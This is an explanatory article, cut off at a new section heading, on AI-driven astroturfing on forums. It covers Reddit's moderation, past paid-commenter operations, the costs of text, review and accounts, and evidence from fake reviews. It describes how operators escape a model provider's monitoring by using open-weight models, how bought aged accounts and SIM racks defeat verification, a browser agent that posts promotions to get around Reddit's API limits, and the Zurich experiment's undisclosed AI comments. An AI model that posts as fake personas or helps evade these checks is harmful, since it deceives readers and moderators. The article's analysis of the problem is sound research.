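# Automated commenting with language models: why marketers and political actors do it, how much there is, and what it achieves

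## What astroturfing is and what language models changed

Astroturfing is an organized campaign that poses as the independent views of many ordinary people. It is much older than language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Automated commenting is astroturfing in which language models write the posts and comments. Companies do it to sell things. Governments, parties and their contractors do it to shift opinion, or at least to make it look as if the public already agrees with them.

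*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "astroturfing" to 1985, when Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas, received many letters opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. Bentsen supposedly replied that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass, and that this was "generated mail". The story may not be accurate, and it leaves unclear whether the liquor lobby wrote the letters itself, paid others to write them, or drafted them for real citizens to sign.

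### Astroturfing and its neighbors

Astroturfing is different from disinformation, although some scholars use the terms as synonyms. Disinformation is false content that somebody spreads on purpose, whereas an astroturfed comment can be true in every word. For example, a mattress company might run forty accounts that each report a good night's sleep. If the mattress is comfortable, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the reviews, even though the forty customers don't exist. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) argues that the deception lies in the fake crowd, and that the usual methods for detecting disinformation therefore fail against astroturfing.

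Astroturfing hides what *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) calls the "who" and the "why" of a message. An open advertisement shows both, so readers know who paid and can discount the praise accordingly. The same is true when a company answers complaints on a forum under its own name.

Ordinary people who use AI to polish their own comments are not astroturfing. Someone unsure of their English may ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a landlord. The resulting text is machine-generated, but it comes from a real tenant who holds that opinion. A detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, cannot distinguish this comment from one posted by a paid operator with fifty accounts, so a count of machine-written comments does not measure how much astroturfing there is.

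Scholars disagree about how broadly to define astroturfing. *Digital astroturfing in politics* (Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues, 2018) defines online astroturfing as manufactured, deceptive and strategic activity, directed from above by political actors, that mimics "bottom-up activity by autonomous individuals". It excludes fake consumer reviews because their aim is not political. Alloing and colleagues find this definition too restrictive. For comment campaigns they are surely right, because a company and a government ministry both want to win strangers' trust without showing who is paying.

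Some campaigns are hard to classify as astroturfing. In *Trend Alert*, Jakesch et al. (2021) studied an organization that directed its supporters to push chosen topics up Twitter's trend lists during an Indian general election. The supporters meant what they posted, but their posts were not spontaneous. Twitter's rules at the time forbade coordinated "artificial" amplification but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause, and Jakesch et al. thought the definitions too vague to settle whether the campaign was allowed. Automated commenting is usually easier to classify, because the person who appears to hold the opinion is a persona, an identity the operator has invented and given a biography and a posting history.

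### How Reddit ranks and polices comments

Much of this activity targets forums, especially Reddit, which reported 121.4 million daily users for the last quarter of 2025. The site is divided into communities called subreddits, each devoted to one subject. A user starts a thread by posting a link, a question or a few paragraphs, and others reply to the post and to each other.

Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes help determine what the next visitor sees. Posts are ranked by score and age, so a post has to keep collecting votes to hold its place. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction in the online journal *Kairos*, gives the example of two posts with a score of 8, where the one that is half an hour old ranks above the one that is an hour old. Within a thread, the comments with the highest scores come first unless the reader picks another order.

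Votes also count toward an account's karma, a running total on the user's profile. Karma only approximates the votes received, according to Reddit's help pages, as quoted by Android Authority. It still serves as a rough measure of reputation, and some subreddits reject accounts with too little karma, according to the guide site Online Tech Tips.

Reddit (2023), in a report to the State of California, describes a sitewide content policy and additional rules that each subreddit's moderators write and enforce. The moderators are volunteers who usually know their subject. According to company figures cited in 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, moderators made about half of all removals and Reddit's staff made the rest. About three quarters of removals were automatic, two thirds were for spam, and 2.7 percent were for content manipulation. The marketing news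 site PPC Land reported in 2026 that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, claimed the company prevents 23 million views of spam and revokes 2 million inauthentic votes every day. These numbers come from the company and don't show how much slips through. Reddit has also let users hide their posting history, which removes the simplest way for other readers to check a suspicious commenter.

404 Media noted that people frustrated with Google have for years added "Reddit" to the end of their searches. They trust Reddit because a comment, in principle, gets to the top of a thread when strangers with nothing to sell find it useful and a moderator leaves it up, whereas an advertiser pays to appear at the top of a page. People are also more willing to back a cause or trust a brand when others already seem to, an effect marketers call social proof. Redditors know that this makes them a target,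 and some run communities for exposing spammy accounts. Their suspicion helps make the surviving comments believable, which also makes a planted comment more valuable if it survives.

### Paid commenters before language models

People did this work by hand for a long time. In 2005, Reddit's founders filled the site with fake accounts to make it look busier than it was.

By 2011 China had an open market for paid posts and reviews. For *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) copied the public records of two Chinese websites where customers could order small jobs in bulk, such as favorable restaurant reviews, each from a different worker. The worker wrote the review, sent back a link or a screenshot as proof, and waited for the customer to approve it. A forum post cost 19 to 27 cents. Chinese internet users call these workers the "water army", and they were unreliable. On the larger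 site, customers ordered 17.4 million tasks of all kinds in about five years, but workers turned in only 6.3 million submissions. Customers accepted 3.5 million of them, or about one for every five tasks ordered.

The Chinese state seems instead to have used its own employees. Members of the "50c party", the government's undercover commenters, were rumored to earn 50 Chinese cents per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested this on a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. Of the 43,757 posts they extracted, 99.3 percent came from government agencies, among them the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. They found no evidence of bots or payment per post, and they guess that commenting was part of the job. They estimate about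 448 million posts a year nationwide. That is a large extrapolation from one district's emails, though they did check their description of the posts against accounts in other counties and a survey.

About 80 percent of the leaked posts were cheerleading, for example for revolutionary martyrs or the "China Dream", and almost none argued with anyone. King and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of distraction. Cheerleading is also easier for a tax bureau clerk to write between other duties than a reply to a critic, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

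Former staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency have described how it staged arguments. According to DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia’s Trolls*, the company registered in July 2013, and early recruits wrote around 100 comments a day. By 2015 it employed more than 400 people at an address in St. Petersburg, who posted from prepackaged talking points, according to Global Voices (2015). Marat Burkhard, a blogger who spent two months there, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that his quota was 135 comments per twelve-hour shift, each at least 200 characters long. He worked in a team of three that posted on Russian towns' forums, covering 35 of them in a typical assignment. One member played a villain who criticized the authorities, and the other two rebutted him, one with a link and the other with a picture.

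Burkhard earned 45,000 rubles a month. Time reported the same wage from another former employee and put it at about $700. On Burkhard's schedule of two days on and two days off, that comes to about 35 cents a comment, excluding the cost of the building and managers. The managers, who read the writers' work, earned 70,000 to 80,000 rubles. Staff who could work in a foreign language started at 65,000, over 40% more than Burkhard, but even well-paid second-language writers make mistakes that native readers notice. The agency hired Americans when it wanted rallies in American cities. Meduza (2017), summarizing an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC, reported that about 100 local activists were paid almost $80,000 in total over two years and did not know where the money came from.

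The quality of the comments suffered too. Burkhard said most of his colleagues were politically illiterate young people who had to write about Merkel, Greece and North Korea in one week. They had to insert assigned keywords without the case endings that Russian grammar requires, because the keywords were meant for search engines. He doubted that any real person read the comments. Yet the planted topic would rise to the top of Yandex, the Russian search engine, so the comments may have worked without readers.

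Hired commenters also leave traces. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, start from the principal–agent problem in political science. The organizer (the principal) wants convincing, original comments, while the hired commenter (the agent) wants to get through the shift. Because the organizer cannot easily watch everyone, commenters copy. Schoch and colleagues searched the campaigns that Twitter had disclosed, along with one by South Korea's secret service, for accounts that posted or reposted the same message almost simultaneously. On average, 74 percent of a campaign's accounts did so, while the behavior was negligible among comparable ordinary users. Campaign accounts also kept office hours and went quiet on days off. These are mostly campaigns that Twitter caught, so the data may miss more careful operations.

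Before language models, software could already post comments without people typing them, but the comments were even more repetitive. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) recounts a case that Metaxas and Mustafaraj documented during a special election in Massachusetts, when nine fake accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to the same website smearing a candidate. Operators who flooded the US government's net neutrality consultation with form comments in 2017 faced the same trade-off between volume and variety, because more varied comments would still have meant paying people to write them.

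### What the software takes over

A language model writes fluently in every major language, so operators no longer have to pay more for staff who know English, and unlike staff, it doesn't get bored. An operator can get one opinion in ten different wordings with a single instruction. Dawkins and colleagues used this method, among others, to build a collection of 505,159 artificial tweets on eleven contested topics, including abortion and the war in Ukraine.

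Dawkins and colleagues found that a passable imitation takes little effort. Before fine-tuning, the models wrote tweets that were too long and had too many emojis and hashtags. The researchers then fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on at most 2,000 real tweets. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model, took at most three hours, and nearly eliminated most of the stylistic differences. When 250 people tried to tell a fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets from human ones, they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The tweets were short and in English, so the figure does not directly apply to a long exchange on a specialist forum. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write better.

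Campaigns can thus easily avoid the copied wording that exposed hired commenters, although their timing can still reveal them when all the accounts become active on the same instruction. Models also cheaply write replies to what somebody has just said, which Burkhard's team did clumsily. 404 Media described a commercial service whose customers enter a company name and a web address. The software suggests keywords, finds threads that contain them and writes replies that mention the product as if in passing.

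The same article shows the software's limits, since Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's creator displayed as examples. An account with no history looks suspicious to moderators and may not meet a subreddit's karma threshold. To get around this, people buy old accounts with real karma, which they can do even if Online Tech Tips is right that nobody can fake a karma total. A model can write a thousand comments in the time Burkhard took to write one, but they still need upvotes, because comments without upvotes sit at the bottom of the thread, where few people will scroll.

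Astroturfing used to be limited by labor and is now limited by credibility and audience, so the low cost of text is not enough to show whether it is worthwhile. For a company, an automated comment has to bring in more money from customers than it costs to write, place and replace after a ban. The benefit to political sponsors is harder to judge. The clerks in Zhanggong emailed copies of their posts to the propaganda office to claim credit for finished assignments, and in an operation of that kind a comment can benefit its writer even if nobody reads it.

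## What an automated comment costs

A company or ministry that considers a comment campaign faces an investment decision, and one formula describes it:

expected gain = (chance of success × value of success) − cost of the campaign − (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

If the mattress company's comments succeed, it gains sales, but if they are exposed, it faces angry customers and perhaps a fine. A clerk in Zhanggong got credit for a finished assignment, and exposure probably did the clerk little harm. The formula is crude because a campaign can partly succeed, and because the terms depend on each other when an operator can spend more to stay hidden.

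Cost is the easiest term to measure, since researchers have published prices for most of its parts. For a single comment:

cost per comment = text generation + (price of the account ÷ number of comments it posts) + human review

### When a model beats a hired writer

Before ChatGPT, experts disagreed about whether propagandists would gain anything from language models. Doubters argued that hired writers were already very cheap and that somebody would still have to check the model's work. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compared the costs. Press reports on Russian operations suggested that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, or 44 cents on average. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, could write a 40-token post (a token is a word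 or a piece of one) for about a quarter of a cent.

A campaign without any people would always have been cheaper, then, but Musser doubted that many operators would trust the models of 2023 that far. He modeled a team instead, in which the software drafts posts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. The team is cheaper than a writer when

(w/αL + IC) × 1/p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so w/L is the cost of writing one post by hand. α is how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes one, IC is the fee for generating one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. With values from the middle of Musser's ranges, a handwritten post costs 36 cents, while a draft costs 1 cent to generate and 6 cents to review. If half the drafts are usable, each published post costs 14 cents.

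Because the model's fee is small, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. Someone who can check five posts in the time it takes to write one saves money if more than one draft in five is usable. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Musser co-wrote, used this simpler condition.

Nobody had measured α for propaganda, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code, then drew all the uncertain values at random 10,000 times. On average, using the model began to save money when 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent. When 75 percent were usable, it cut writing costs by about two thirds and saved $3 million over 10 million posts. That saving is a rough estimate, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts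 is a realistic number for a state-linked campaign. From the size of the files Twitter released about such campaigns, Musser estimated 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia.

The model covers only writing. Musser left out the accounts, and conceded in a footnote that they often cost more than the content.

### Monitored models and open ones

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers' requests and cut off any who mass-produce propaganda. Musser assumed that each cutoff would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, costing the propagandist $6.84 on average. If 75 percent of the model's outputs were usable and the only alternative were human writers, a company that caught 4 percent of outputs would make its model no cheaper than writing by hand.

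But operators can avoid monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers. They will switch once evading the monitors costs more than using a slightly worse model. Monitoring can therefore cost them no more than the extra expense of using the open model. Musser estimates this at under $250,000 over 10 million posts if the open model is 90 percent as reliable as the commercial one.

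Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for an open model whose drafts are usable 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a commercial model. That gap is narrower, so it should cost less, and his equation yields about $100,000 with average inputs. The lower figures are more believable. The operator keeps most of the $3 million under any of them.

At least one real campaign fits this argument. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from the propaganda campaign known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Its tests supported an earlier finding that the operators had used Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, and suggested that they had also used Mistral models. The study covered articles, not comments, but an operator running Llama can produce either.

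Some operators have not cut costs the way those in Musser's analysis do. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted the stock phrases ChatGPT uses to refuse requests, so somebody was apparently pasting in output from a monitored model without reading it. Musser suspects that many propagandists care more about convenience than price. An office whose budget grows with its staff might even avoid software that replaces employees.

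Operators have little reason to train their own model. Musser estimated that training one would cost $4.6 million and become cheaper than adapting an open model for $600 only after about 410 million posts. China's government commenters may write that many in a year, if the estimate by King and colleagues is right, but they work in many separate offices, none of which would write enough to recover the cost alone.

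### What has changed since 2023

GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output when Musser wrote. In August 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, at the batch rate of $1.25 per million. That is 48 times less, but it compares a top model with a small one. GPT-3.5, the cheap model of 2023, cost about $2 per million, 30 times less than GPT-4. The price of text from cheap models has therefore fallen only somewhat since 2023, and the larger change is in its quality.

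*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models on consumer hardware, giving each one a persona with a background, a tone and a political position to maintain. It concluded that influence content could already be produced with full automation. In Musser's terms, p, the share of outputs that are usable, has risen, and for some uses an operator may no longer need a person to review them.

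Goldstein and colleagues had tried to predict where such improvements would lead. Their paper grew out of a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021 and sorted the likely changes into actors, behavior and content. They expected a larger and more varied set of actors to run influence operations, because doing so would cost less, and they expected firms that sell propaganda as a service to play a larger role. One person had already shown how little it could cost by adapting a public model to imitate the forum 4chan and using it to post more than 30,000 messages there. They also expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with people one on one. They thought the content would become more persuasive, especially from propagandists who knew little about their audience's language or culture, and harder to detect, because accounts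 would no longer copy each other's text.

The prediction about content has held up well. Participants in the study by Dawkins and colleagues could barely distinguish a fine-tuned model's tweets from human ones. University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to change their minds, and tailored some to the reader's apparent age, gender and politics. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the experiment, reports that no forum user raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. The prediction about actors is harder to check because undiscovered operations aren't counted.

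### What an account costs

Most platforms text a code to anyone who registers, on the assumption that each phone number belongs to a real person. Sellers get around this check with racks of SIM cards, and charge customers for each code they receive for them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper in *Science* that introduced the index, covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The index averages the prices of several large sellers and gives more weight to those with more stock, according to its *Methodology*.

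Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. These figures come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which attributes the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Meta's platforms were among the cheapest, at a global average of 8 cents. X and Instagram cost 10 cents, TikTok and LinkedIn 11 cents, Telegram 89 cents and WhatsApp $1.02.

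Quality also affects the price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with numbers from one large seller and over 90 percent with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the kind of phone number. Sellers can get virtual numbers cheaply in bulk, but many platforms reject them, while a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's.

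Elections seem to raise prices on some platforms. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price rose an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so an operator who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. On Facebook, they argue, an account registered in Russia can discuss an American election without most readers noticing. This is plausible, but the index records only prices and stock, so it can't show who is buying or why.

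A newly verified account costs little because it has no history. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a research center accredited by NATO, found new fake Instagram accounts for under one euro cent. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) collected 38,253 advertisements for accounts, most of them better established. The median asking price was $14 for Facebook, $17 for X and $298 for Instagram, though sellers may accept less. The Instagram accounts that advertised a follower count had a median of about 27,000 followers, so buyers were paying for an audience as well as an older account.

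### A bill for 10,000 comments

These prices can be used to estimate the cost of a campaign of 10,000 comments made with the Zurich experiment's method. For each comment in that experiment, software wrote 16 drafts, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner before it was posted.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* spent $3,514.92 to run 10.68 million items through its model. On average, each item cost a thirtieth of a cent and produced about 180 tokens, roughly the length of a substantial forum comment. The Zurich method needs 31 such runs per comment, 16 to write drafts and 15 to compare them. At that rate, the whole campaign comes to about $102.

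Having a person check each of 10,000 comments once would cost about $608 if the reviewer earns $5.47 an hour and checks 90 posts an hour, the midpoints of Musser's ranges. This is probably too low for a forum, where comments are longer than tweets and the reviewer should also read the thread. At California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, the same review would cost about $1,880.

**Accounts.** The Zurich team posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They came from 34 accounts, or about 52 comments each. At that rate, 10,000 comments would take 193 accounts. The Cambridge and Beluri figures above do not include Reddit, so the table instead uses the prices of an American phone verification, a median X account and a median Instagram account.

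| | New account, 26 cents | Established account, $17 | Account with a large following, $298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $102 | $102 | $102 |
| Human review | $608 | $608 | $608 |
| 193 accounts | $50 | $3,281 | $57,514 |
| **Total** | **$760** | **$3,991** | **$58,224** |
| Cost per comment | 8 cents | 40 cents | $5.82 |
| **Total if accounts last half as long** | **$810** | **$7,255** | **$115,440** |

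Generating the text is never the main expense. With new accounts, review makes up 80 percent of the total, and an operator who skips it pays about $150. With established accounts, buying the accounts makes up 82 percent. The middle column is the most realistic for a subreddit that blocks new accounts, although a Reddit account needs karma rather than followers and could cost more or less than $17. The totals exclude bought upvotes, posting software and the wages of whoever runs the campaign.

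If each account posts 26 comments before it is lost, the operator needs 385 accounts. That adds 7 percent to the cost of the cheapest campaign and 82 percent to the cost of the middle one. Such losses are realistic. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement on seven platforms, and five weeks later an average of 50 percent of the accounts that had delivered it were gone, up from 13 percent in their previous round. The share was 82 percent on X and 4 percent on TikTok. Those were spam accounts, which are easier to catch than a careful persona. The figure of 52 comments per account is also uncertain, since it reflects how much the Zurich team posted in about four months, and an account might survive for more or less time.

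The saving from language models also depends on the price of the accounts. At Musser's middle wage and pace, writing the 10,000 comments by hand would take 667 hours and cost about $3,650. Using a model and a reviewer instead makes the campaign 79 percent cheaper with new accounts, 42 percent cheaper with established ones, and only 5 percent cheaper with the $298 accounts. Musser's figure of a two-thirds saving is too high for any campaign that needs accounts with a history.

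*Gaming Consensus* (2026) reached a similar result for manipulating votes on the fact-checks that X users write for each other. Keeping an account's phone number active costs about $3 a month, whereas casting a vote by hand costs about 5 cents in labor.

Buyers who only want to raise a post's comment count can pay much less than any of these totals. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments on their test advertisements, or 0.7 euro cents each. In 2019, €300 bought 3,530 comments along with likes, views and followers, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*. Comments at that price can make a post look busy, but they would not last long in a forum thread where people read and vote on each one.

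### From cost to expected gain

Suppose the mattress company makes $200 on each sale. It would need 4 extra sales to cover the $760 campaign and 20 to cover the $3,991 one. Suppose it also estimates a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost it $50,000 in lost business and legal trouble. The last term of the formula then adds $2,500, or another 13 sales. That is more than three times the $760 cost of the cheaper campaign. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company with a reputation might reasonably decline a campaign it could easily afford, while an anonymous seller with no reputation to lose would go ahead.

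An operator can also reduce risk by spending more. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which organizers use AI to write a different message for each supporter in that person's own style. The supporters then post the messages under their real identities. Recruiting people costs more than running bots, but the result may count as legitimate campaigning where a network of fake accounts would be illegal. Because supporters use their own accounts, the organizer also doesn't have to buy established ones, which are the largest expense for operators who use them.

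## Selling products to the people who read forums

Companies plant comments on forums to reach people who are deciding what to buy. Someone who asks which mattress is best for a sore back gets a reply that looks like advice from another customer, from an account with no visible tie to the seller.

ReplyGuy, a service that 404 Media investigated in 2024, finds suitable threads and writes the replies. Examples on its website showed accounts recommending a text-to-voice product and a debt consolidation program. By default, the replies came from ReplyGuy's own pool of Reddit and Twitter accounts. The company said many of the replies would get lots of upvotes. It also advised customers to think of the service as an investment, because people would keep coming across a Reddit post for a long time.

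That second claim depends on Google often ranking Reddit threads near the top of its results. A comment added to such a thread can reach shoppers long after the person who asked the question has bought something. Marketers call this "parasite SEO". SEO stands for search engine optimization, the work of getting pages to rank higher.

Astral, a startup that appeared in 2025, used an AI agent that operates a web browser. Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit* describes a video in which Astral's founder, Savannah Feder, showed the agent logging in to Reddit, opening a subreddit for product managers, searching for posts about "user research" and writing a reply that promoted a product without sounding too much like a sales pitch. Feder said the agent used a browser because Reddit restricts automated posting through its API, the official channel for other companies'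 software. The video demonstrated that the agent could post the comment, but not that the comment would lead anyone to buy the product.

The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes a suspected case from 2026. A Reddit user asked whether anyone had tried a particular hypochlorous acid spray, which people use for acne. One account replied that it hadn't, but that it really liked a similar spray from Honeydew Labs, and mentioned the spray's concentration and an endorsement from an eczema association. The same account had praised the spray in several other threads. Honeydew Labs did not respond to The Verge, so it is unclear whether the company, an agency or an enthusiastic customer ran the account, or whether software wrote the comments.

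A sales comment has to name the product, which makes it easier to recognize as an advertisement. Political comments often don't have this weakness. A moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit told The Verge that advertisers use exact names and keywords, while ordinary people might not even mention the brand of their new smartwatch.

### Agencies that do it by hand

Some agencies run similar campaigns with human writers. In 2025, one of them, the video game marketing agency Trap Plan, published an article about how it had promoted War Robots: Frontiers, a free game about fighting robots. Kotaku's *Company Used Fake Reddit Posts To Advertise Game, Then Deleted The Evidence* reports that the agency wrote more than 40 posts for subreddits such as r/pcmasterrace, some of them in the style of a player who had just found the game. Its staff played the game to record footage and form believable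 opinions. In a later version of the article, quoted in PC Gamer's *Game marketing company takes down blog post* (2025), the agency counted about 100 posts and comments and boasted that even moderators had taken them for ordinary discussion.

The agency said its 40 posts had collected 2,420 upvotes and brought about 1,500 installs, or about 37 per post, according to Spilled.gg's *Marketing agency publicly brags about running deceptive astroturfing campaign*. It also said that the game's peak number of simultaneous players had grown from double digits to over 300, an increase of 3,599 percent, which is possible only if the game started with about ten players. The agency gave these figures while advertising its own services, and the game was free, so the installs were not sales. The agency had also timed the posts before a promotion on the streaming site Twitch, so some of the new players may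 have come from there.

When redditors found the article, Trap Plan deleted it. Its chief executive told Kotaku that the agency had used no bots or fake accounts, and that the game's developer had neither commissioned nor endorsed the posts. PC Gamer expected at least a few angry reviews of the game but found only one that mentioned the campaign. The agency took most of the blame, so the developer lost little from the exposure. If that is typical, hiring an agency reduces the last term of the expected-gain formula.

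The founders of the music agency Chaotic Good Projects were just as frank in a live interview with Billboard in March 2026, where they described how they create fake fan accounts to post and comment (Michigan Public, 2026). In remarks quoted in New York's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026), one founder, Jesse Coren, reasoned that many people adopt the first comment they see about an album as their own opinion, even if they haven't heard all of it. His co-founder suggested that as soon as a band's television appearance was online, they could post a hundred times that it was the best performance of the year. After a backlash from fans, the company said this example was hypothetical and that its "narrative campaigns" were mostly public relations advice.

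Experimental evidence also suggests that the first vote on a comment influences later ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a social news site a single upvote. This made later positive votes 32 percent more likely and raised the comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. A single downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The results suggest that on a forum that sorts comments by score, a seller who pays for one early upvote may gain more without paying for them. However, the comments were genuine, so the experiment does not show that a vote would help an obvious advertisement.

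Disguised promotion is also cheap. New York's article mostly covers "clipping", in which an agency pays people to post short videos from ordinary-looking accounts. A campaign typically costs the client about $1 per thousand views, compared with perhaps $10 for a billboard and $30 or more for a television spot. Replying to people by hand costs more. Court documents from the legal fight between the actors Blake Lively and Justin Baldoni mention a contractor who charged $25,000 a month to exchange replies with critical accounts. Baldoni's attorney denied that there was any smear campaign.

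Clients rarely learn what effect their spending had. Streams of Justin Bieber's songs rose 171 percent in the week of his first Coachella performance in 2026, while somebody was paying for clips of it. But he was headlining one of the biggest festivals in the world, which could also have raised streams, so nobody can say how much the clips added.

### What a fake review earns

Amazon offers better evidence, because researchers can see both the fake reviews and how well the product sells. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products seeking reviews there between October 2019 and June 2020. A reviewer in these groups buys the product, leaves five stars and gets a full refund through PayPal. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also paid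 reviewers cash, averaging $6.24.

The seller therefore gives away one unit and loses the taxes and fees on a sale that brought in nothing. He and colleagues calculate how many extra sales it takes to recover this:

extra sales needed = (1 − λ + τ + f + c) ÷ (λ − c)

Here λ is the seller's gross margin (the share of the price left after paying to make the product), τ is sales tax, f is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. The numerator is the cost of one fake review as a share of the price, and the denominator is the profit on one real sale, also as a share of the price. For example, a seller might charge $25 for a product that costs $15 to make, in a category where Amazon's commission is 8 percent. With average US sales tax, a fake review costs the seller $19.36 and a real sale earns $8, so the review has to bring in 2.4 sales to break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the review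 has to bring in 8.1 sales. At the same price, fake reviews are therefore a better investment for sellers whose products cost less to make.

A forum comment breaks even much more easily. With established accounts, 10,000 comments worked out at about 40 cents each. At $8 of profit per sale, one comment in twenty would have to lead to a sale to cover that cost. With the most expensive accounts, at $5.82 a comment, about three in four would have to. Neither figure includes the cost of buying votes or of being caught.

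After sellers began recruiting, their products received roughly twice as many reviews per week. The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, then declined once the campaign ended, but the products kept a better position in Amazon's search results for at least two months.

These sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at about the same time, so the reviews may not explain the extra sales. To separate the causes, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers around then and gained almost no additional reviews. Products whose sellers recruited at other times ended up with a sales rank about 31 percent lower than those 74, where a lower number means more sales. (The manuscript gives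 the gap as 45.5 percent, which is how much higher the rank number of the 74 products was.) A comparison group of 74 is small, but the difference disappeared when He and colleagues repeated the test with false dates for the deletion, as it should if the deletion caused it.

The reviews therefore increased sales. He and colleagues also call them profitable, but that is less certain for the average seller. The products had been getting about six reviews a week, so doubling that added more reviews than sales, which rose by four units, and some of those units went to the paid reviewers. But sales had been falling before most campaigns and kept falling for the unlucky 74, so the true gain was probably larger than four units.

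Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of these products' reviews, but usually too late to prevent sellers from benefiting. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign the researchers observed lasted six days. A forum comment can also benefit a seller if shoppers read it before a moderator removes it.

### Whether the words matter

Forum comments have no star ratings, so it matters how much the text of a fake review contributes on its own. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues tested this on 10,000 people in Britain. On an imitation of Amazon, each participant chose among five equally priced products of one type (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners). Which?, the consumer organization that funded the study, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't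 Buy". Participants had a chance of receiving the product they chose, which gave them some reason to choose well.

Without fake reviews, about one person in ten chose the worst product on the page. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more, so the two together more than doubled demand for the product. Akesson and colleagues estimate that this cost shoppers 12 cents for every dollar spent, including 7 cents due to the written reviews.

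One group saw sloppy fake reviews, in which the reviewer might admit to being paid or describe the wrong product. These worked about as well as the careful fakes, partly because people in that group were less likely to read the reviews. This suggests that shoppers can't be relied on to protect themselves, and that a language model's better prose might not sell much more. The model's advantages would then be lower costs and getting past moderators, who read more carefully than shoppers do.

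The fake text had less effect on people who said they did not trust reviews, but it still raised their demand for the bad product by 4 points. A warning at the top of the page, with tips for spotting fakes, reduced the overall loss by 44 percent. Frequent online shoppers were more easily misled than others.

Both studies concern reviews that people wrote for shopping pages, where the reader has already decided to buy something and can do so with one click. A forum reader is further from a purchase, and other users can answer a planted comment or vote it down. But forum readers believe they are hearing from people with nothing to sell, so a comment that goes unchallenged might be more persuasive than a review. The Amazon figures therefore don't show whether AI-written comments would sell more or less than those reviews did. Trap Plan's installs are a closer comparison, but people wrote those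 posts too.

### Which businesses cheat

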